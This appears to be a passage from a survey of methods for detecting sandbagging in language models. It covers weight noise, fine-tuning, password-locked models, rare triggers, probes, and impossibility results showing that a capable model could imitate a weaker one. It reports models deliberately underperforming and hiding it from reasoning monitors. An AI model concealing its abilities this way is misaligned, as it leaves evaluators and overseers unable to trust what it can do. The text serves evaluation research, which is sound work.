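*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes tests of weight noise on the same models after the audit. The noise sometimes improved a sandbagging model's performance, with a ratio of 1.25 in one of the clearer examples, but the researchers judged the method unreliable. It also couldn't distinguish sandbagging from benign underperformance, in which the prompt or test setup doesn't bring out a model's full ability. Testing many noise levels takes a lot of compute, especially when each task takes an AI agent a long time.

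### Further training on the task

Training a model on correct solutions gives it practice in making full attempts, and a large gain may mean it had been holding back. Tice and colleagues recount that earlier researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and that a small set of good demonstrations recovered the ability without the password. In the UK audit, training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so Taylor and colleagues warn that treating any gain as a sign of sandbagging would produce false alarms.

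Suppose a model's score rises from 40 to 75 percent after training. The model may have been withholding answers, or it may have had the ability but misunderstood the format. It may also have learned something new. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model that already has an ability and one that lacks it can start from the same score, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. The scores before and after training therefore can't show which happened.

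The training method also doesn't show whether training revealed a withheld ability or created a new one. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), good enough demonstrations can teach a model to do things it would never have done by itself. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful outputs. If it keeps the model close to its original version, it may only make existing behavior more common.

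The amount of training data is more informative about whether the model already had the ability. Ten answers to four-option questions contain at most 20 bits of information, which is far too little to teach hundreds of unrelated facts. If training on those ten answers raised accuracy from 25 to 80 percent on 1,000 new questions about unrelated facts, the model almost certainly knew most of those facts already. But if one short rule solves all the questions, the model could have learned the rule from ten examples. A gain after training on thousands of worked solutions would be even harder to interpret.

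Evaluators can also give the same training to comparison models that they have good reason to think are honest. If those models start at about 40 percent and reach 50, the suspect model's rise to 75 is 25 points more than expected. This would be stronger evidence of withheld ability than the 35-point gain alone, though the suspect model might just learn faster. The comparison models should therefore be similar to it in size and prior training, and evaluators need enough of them to measure how much honest models' gains vary.

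The score after training is useful even when the cause of a gain is unclear. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks they are evaluating, as a short-term way to remove possible sandbagging. If a single demonstration raises a model's score on a dangerous task to 75 percent, someone with access to the model's weights could probably do the same, whether or not the model had been hiding the ability.

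## What behavior alone can establish

Without further assumptions, a language model's responses cannot determine both its ability and its willingness, no matter how many tests it takes, because a capable model could respond exactly as a weaker one would. This limits what evaluators can conclude from a low score much more than from a high one.

### The imitation argument

S is the capable model and W is the weaker one. On a four-option question whose correct answer is A, W picks A 40 percent of the time, B 30 percent, C 20 percent and D 10 percent. S could answer correctly but picks each option with the same probability as W. S also matches W's probabilities on every other question, including follow-ups that depend on its earlier responses.

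Suppose model S has high ability and low willingness, model W has low ability and full willingness, and every dataset an evaluator might collect is as probable from S as from W. Anything the evaluator calculates from the data, such as an average score, a person-fit statistic or a classifier's output, then has the same distribution for both models. A test that flags S as a sandbagger 90 percent of the time will also flag W 90 percent of the time. If the evaluator thought before testing that there was a 5 percent chance the model was S rather than W, that chance is still 5 percent after a million responses. The responses therefore can't identify the model's ability or its willingness.

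S only has to imitate W on the tests the evaluator gives. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a version of this for models whose behavior depends on signs of an evaluation. Passing a finite set of tests then shows only that a model belongs to a class whose members behave alike on those tests but may behave differently elsewhere. The proof covers both models that hold back on purpose and models that have merely overfitted to features of tests. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied when prompts explicitly signaled an evaluation but behaved differently when they only implied one. This example shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that they are common.

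### Mahran's version

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) asks what an evaluator can learn, given which inputs the evaluator and the model can each tell apart. The paper represents the evaluator and the model each by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members the evaluator or model can't tell apart.

In Mahran's example, a judge looks only at the final digit of a worked solution. The reasoning can be valid or flawed and the digit can be anything from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible solutions, which the judge sorts into ten pairs. The judge sends a model one of these solutions, and the model passes if it returns a solution that the judge can't distinguish from the one it received. Mahran calls this an echo test.

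Suppose one model reads both the reasoning and the digit, and another reads only the digit. If both always return a valid solution with the right digit, their replies are identical on all twenty inputs, so the judge can't tell that one of them reads the reasoning. But a model that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to a valid solution ending in 8 and a valid solution ending in 3, so the judge will see it fail on at least one of them.

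Mahran proves this in general. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws can pass the echo test, whether or not it draws others. A model that misses one of those distinctions will fail if the evaluator tests both of the inputs it separates. Passing therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can distinguish. Mahran also proves a version of the imitation argument, that a model can copy a weaker model exactly if it draws every distinction the weaker model draws. No evaluator who sees only behavior could then tell the two apart.

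Treating failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would give backwards results. An evaluator who did this and tested every input would flag every honest model that misses one of the evaluator's distinctions, and would never flag a concealing model that passes.

The proofs assume that a model's reply can depend only on the current input, so the model can't remember earlier questions. The model may choose randomly if the random seed counts as part of the input. If the evaluator can't hold the seed fixed, a model that confuses 3 with 8 might get both right by luck, but the probability of getting every trial right is at most 1/4 with one trial per input, or 1/1,024 with five. When Mahran proves that a model "can" copy a weaker one, he means that some rule for turning the first model's perceptions into replies would do so. The model might be unable to compute that rule, or might not know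 how the weaker model behaves.

The echo test also measures something narrower than ability. A program that copies its input will pass, even if it can't solve anything. A model that can't distinguish two problems with different answers must get at least one of them wrong, but being able to distinguish them doesn't guarantee that it can solve either.

### Rare triggers

A model might imitate a weaker one except on a few inputs, as models do when trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, bounds an evaluator's chance of finding such an exception. If a random fraction ε of inputs triggers the hidden behavior, each new query has a probability ε of hitting a trigger, and the chance that any of m queries hits one is at most mε. Choosing queries based on earlier responses doesn't help, because until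 a query hits a trigger, the model responds exactly as one without triggers would.

If ε is 0.001, then 100 queries have at most a 10 percent chance of revealing the behavior. An evaluator who samples inputs at random would need about 3,000 queries for a 95 percent chance, which is feasible. Finding a password is much harder, because there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, strings of eight lowercase letters. An evaluator who tries a million different strings has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of success. Someone who knows the password could use it every time, so a behavior that evaluators never see could still be common after release.

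These are worst cases, in which the triggers follow no pattern and the model gives no hint of them elsewhere. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. If a model underperforms on every question about biological weapons, for example, an evaluator could guess the pattern and test for it.

### Splitting behavior into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar problem in inferring what people want. They split a person's behavior into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

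In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he probably will. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites.

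Behavior alone can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behavior. One explanation that always works is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Another is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

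Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given a program for the behavior, either of those two explanations takes only a little extra code, so both are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, and it describes a person who has the opposite goals but pursues them so badly that the behavior is the same. If the reversal took three extra bits and each bit halved an explanation's prior probability, the original would be favored by 8 to 1. No amount of behavioral data would change those odds, but a different programming language might.

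They also conjecture that the true split is much more complex than these explanations, because it would have to specify the size of every human bias. But people's behavior is itself complex, and their real goals and planning could be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, simplicity would only weakly favor the true split over its reversal.

### How far the analogy goes

A model's behavior depends on both its ability and its willingness, and we observe neither directly. Two extreme explanations always fit the behavior we see. The model may be willing to do everything but able to do only what it does, or able to do everything but willing to do only what it does. Both explanations are easy to describe once we know the behavior, so preferring the simpler one gives us little help in choosing between them.

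Behavior rules out no reward function, but it does rule out some levels of ability. A model that writes a correct proof of a hard theorem must have been able to. Reversing both ability and willingness leaves the behavior unchanged only when the model fails. A model that is able but unwilling fails, and so does one that is willing but unable. A model that is neither able nor willing would not match the success of one that is both.

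If we knew how a model would respond to every possible prompt, including prompts containing any password, we could look for the ones under which it does best, leaving out those that give away the answer. This would reveal any ability the model ever uses. We would remain uncertain only about abilities that no prompt brings out. Harding and Sharadin might not count these as abilities, but further training could still bring them out.

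Armstrong and Mindermann think that correctly splitting human behavior into preferences and rationality requires normative assumptions, for example about what counts as rational. But once we have defined an earnest attempt, whether a model would succeed if it made one is a factual question.

### Success, failure and imperfect imitation

A high score is strong evidence of ability. A model guessing at random would get 60 or more of 100 four-option questions right less than once in a trillion tests. Withholding answers can only lower a score, so apart from luck, the score is a lower bound on ability. But if the model memorized the answers in training, the bound applies only to those questions, not to the subject they are supposed to test.

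Broad success can reveal something about a model's internal workings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a wide range of tasks must have a predictive model of its environment encoded in its behavior. The proof covers only simple environments that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't show how the agent uses that predictive model. Failure doesn't support a comparable conclusion about what a model lacks. Mahran therefore argues that a developer who cites behavior alone as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model cooperated with the test.

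Still, good imitation is difficult because S has to predict which questions W gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. Suppose W passes 45 of 50 easy questions and 5 of 50 hard ones. If S aims for the same total by failing half of each set at random, it will pass only about 25 of the easy ones, and person-fit statistics may detect this. In an experiment that Mahran discusses, a monitor read the reasoning of models that had been told to sandbag. When the models knew about the monitor, it approved 16 to 36 percent of the attempts that lowered the score, so most attempts to hide sandbagging failed. When they did not know, it approved 2 to 6 percent.

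A clumsy imitation is evidence of concealment only if the evaluator knows how honest models behave. Mahran points out that whatever S does, some honest model would do the same. For example, an honest model that loses half of its answers to formatting errors would get the same scores as S on both the easy and the hard questions.

Most refusals are open, so they don't imitate a lack of ability. The theorems show only that perfect concealment is possible. To judge how likely it is, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as whether the model can recognize tests and whether its training gave it an incentive to underperform.

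### Restricted models and other sciences

Identification can become possible again if the analyst restricts the kinds of agent considered. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that plan optimally except for a known amount of randomness. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to infer. The action probabilities in each situation sum to one, so they supply only 30 independent numbers, leaving 10 degrees of freedom in the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that every reward can be determined up to a shared constant by also observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment, or with a second discount rate, which sets how much it values later rewards.

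These proofs assume that the analyst knows how the agent plans. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treated the discount rates of two expert agents as unknown in a toy problem. Every pair of rates it tried gave a reward function that reproduced both experts' behavior, but about 40 percent of these reward functions generalized poorly to new tasks. Similarly, the two-step model separates ability from willingness only if its assumptions about how they combine are right.

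The need for untestable assumptions is not a good reason to call ability unmeasurable, because every science relies on them. A physicist could describe the universe as having no laws, only a complete list of everything that happens, and nobody gives up physics for that reason. But unlike the choice of how to describe the universe, the choice between S and W has practical consequences, because they would behave very differently if someone trained them to make full use of what they know. Some language models also behave differently because they are being tested, which chemicals do not.

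### Changing the conditions or the model

Different kinds of evidence require different assumptions.

| Evidence | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scores under one set of conditions | None | The model tried on every item, or its willingness follows a known pattern |
| Responses under different prompts or incentives | Willingness is the same under all conditions | The change didn't affect ability, and the model made an earnest attempt under at least one condition |
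| Responses after weight noise or further training | Some prompt would bring out the unmodified model's ability | The change revealed an ability instead of creating one, and was enough to stop the model from holding back |
| Records of how developers trained the model | The test responses alone show whether the model tries | What the model learned in training carries over to the test |
| Internal activations | Withheld ability leaves a trace in the responses | The internal signal means what the analyst thinks it means |

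*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that passive observation can be insufficient to predict what an agent would do in a new situation, even when the agent isn't holding back. In the paper's example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect its patients and always chooses the one it expects to work better. Observers want to know which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by a second drug. The AI could have either of two internal models of the disease that fit all the observations but favor different treatments for these patients.

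The observations still limit the advantage that the AI would expect from one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so either treatment could be better. Giving some patients the second drug and observing what the AI chose would show which.

However, new prompts don't defeat the imitation argument, because a prompt is another input. S can copy W whether or not the prompt includes an incentive to underperform.

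Noise and further training do get around it, because they produce a different model, which may no longer imitate W. Mahran suggests a stricter test of whether noise has revealed a hidden ability. If noise has stopped a model from recognizing an instruction to underperform, the noisy model should give the same reply to each question with the instruction as without it. Tice and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

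Rewarding only correct answers in training also doesn't guarantee that a model tries on every task, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, an engineer trains a model to say whether code is correct, and the engineer's labels are always right. The model might learn either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These two behaviors differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contains no such bugs.

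Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method based only on feedback about behavior can't guarantee an honest model if the method doesn't favor one fully capable model over another and the evaluator would make mistakes on some inputs outside the training data. They don't show that dishonesty is likely. By similar reasoning, a model rewarded for success on tasks that people can check might learn to try on every task, or only on those that look checkable.

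### Looking inside the model

Internal evidence could distinguish S from W, because two models can respond identically and still work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about Alice. If we could see whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's confidence, we could work out what she wanted. But we would have to be sure that we had correctly identified her estimate.

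The same difficulty arises with language models. Suppose a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, identifies the right answer to 80 percent of questions, while the model answers only 40 percent correctly. The model may be withholding answers it could give. It may also encode information that it can't use when it writes an answer, or the probe may have learned to solve some of the questions by itself. Researchers could try to choose between these explanations by altering the activations and checking whether the model's answers improve, but that is behavioral evidence again. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because it may give the same reading for two internal states that the model processes differently.

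Even a good probe needs testing on cases where the truth is known. Srivastava gives a formula that corrects for a probe's errors. Suppose a probe catches 80 percent of responses in which a model is holding back and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If it flags 14 percent of a new model's responses, the true share is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 12 percent. But if it wrongly flags 10 percent of the others on the new model, the true share is only about 6 percent.

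Researchers have to estimate these error rates on models whose willingness they already know, such as models they have trained or told to underperform. This assumes that a model that learned to underperform on its own would be similar internally to these models.

Combining several sources of evidence makes concealment harder. Mahran proves that a model that controls one source, such as its written reasoning, can use it to hide only what no other source reveals. This holds if the model can't affect the other sources and the evaluator checks all of them against one another. Asking the model to explain its answer in the same text doesn't add an independent source, but a system log that the model can't edit does. A probe also adds one, to the extent that the model can't shape its own activations.
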